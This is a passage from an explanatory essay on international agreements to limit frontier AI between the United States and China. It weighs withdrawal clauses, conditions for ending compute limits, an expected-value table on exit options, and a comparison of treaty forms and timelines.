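Scher and colleagues would let a country withdraw from their proposed treaty if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Arms treaties commonly use this wording, but the rest of the clause is unusual. The country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

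The paper calls these barriers to withdrawal necessary because one withdrawal could restart the race. It also mentions stronger ones left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. American and Chinese generals would probably consider such a switch a weapon.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI: Objectives and Exit*, Finke (2026) asked when a limit on computing power should end, and found that none of the treaties surveyed defined a goal that would end the whole agreement once its members had met it. The treaties mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

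Finke judged possible conditions for lifting the treaty's limits by how well they track the danger, how easily everyone can tell when they are met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked before. The conditions easiest to check tend to be poor guides to danger. Everyone knows when a fixed date arrives, for example, but companies could spend the preceding months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would show little about the stronger models that the treaty prevented, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research would be a better guide, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough.

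Finke therefore recommended a first period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. Any country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that was roughly the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up.

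### Does an easy exit help?

Governments may be more willing to join an agreement if they have a credible way to leave it, because their views on AI's risks and benefits are likely to change quickly. Finke argued that governments are also more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom.

Suppose a government thinks a limit has a 70 percent chance of proving worthwhile, with a benefit of 10, and a 30 percent chance of proving a mistake. The loss from a mistake is 40 if the government cannot leave the agreement but only 5 if it can.

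| Terms | Expected value | Join? |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 | No |
| Exit allowed | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 | Yes |
| Exit allowed, but the rival's restraint is less reliable, so the benefit falls to 2 | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1 | No |

The last row contains the main argument against an easy exit. A government joins partly to restrain its rival, and a treaty does little to restrain a rival that can leave in four months. That rival could buy chips for permitted work, prepare its engineers and give notice when it was ready to race. The other side would know this and might start preparing too, so the treaty could weaken before either side left.

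An agreement that is easy to leave would probably worry China more than the United States. American companies have far more computing power, so they would gain more from a sudden return to unrestricted training. Chinese officials have also seen Trump withdraw the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, the INF Treaty and, twice, the Paris climate agreement.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. In support, the paper cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from other treaties. But the naval treaty let its members leave after the end of 1936, so it is better evidence for a guaranteed minimum period than for having no exit. Under international law, omitting the clause would generally bar a country from leaving without the others' consent, but nobody could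 force the United States or China to stay.

A compromise might bind both countries to the limits for a few years, then let either withdraw on perhaps a year's notice, with inspections continuing until the withdrawal takes effect. The departing country would keep its chips, so the clause would restrain it less than Scher and colleagues want. But both governments have accepted treaties that they can leave on 90 days' notice, and a clause requiring them to disable their own data centres before leaving would almost certainly keep them from joining.

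### The forms compared

| Form | Sovereignty given up | What each side discloses | US approval | Main remaining risk | Acceptable to both now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in parallel | None | Testing methods and general results, by choice | None | Either side may hide dangers or keep racing | Yes |
| Political commitment | No legal freedom, but a breach has political costs | Usually nothing | None | Either side may break or drop it | Yes, if narrow |
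| Binding rule on nuclear launch | The right to automate the launch decision | Little or nothing | Probably the president alone; a short law would be safer | False warnings from AI; no verification | Probably |
| Broad limit on AI development | Control over large-scale training, some research and many data centres | Chip locations, computing use, and some code and data | Senate treaty vote or approval by both houses, plus laws binding companies | Secret projects, leaked secrets and sudden withdrawal | No |

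### Are modest steps too slow?

People who expect superintelligence within a few years have good reason to find the acceptable options inadequate, because none would stop a company from training a dangerous model. Building a lasting arrangement for talks would alone take one to two years, by Asia Society's estimate. Scher and colleagues cited a trend in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, which would leave a ninth after two years. The more recent estimate of a sixfold yearly cut would leave a thirty-sixth.

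Waiting would also make a broad limit harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues pointed out that chips will spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, which would require much more intrusive checks.

Sheehan conceded part of this. He wrote that, depending on how the technology develops, safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", in which case "we will need to adapt quickly". He did not say what evidence should prompt governments to adapt or what they should do next. He defends the approach by arguing that they have to start somewhere and that unrealistic initial goals could ruin the effort. His argument is persuasive about what the two governments can sign this year, but it does not show that they have time to proceed slowly.

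The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Scher and colleagues also sketched a gradual route to their treaty, which they presented as possible but did not recommend. It begins with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. The two governments would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of very large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after taking these steps.

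The early stages resemble what Sheehan wants. The main difference is that Scher and colleagues would also start tracking chips and developing verification tools now, so that a stricter agreement would be ready if leaders changed their minds. Governments could do this while pursuing the modest steps. Early preparation helped in a smaller way after Chernobyl, when governments quickly agreed on an accident-reporting convention, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. A limit on AI would be far harder to negotiate than a duty to report, and preparation would help only if the first serious warning left time to act.
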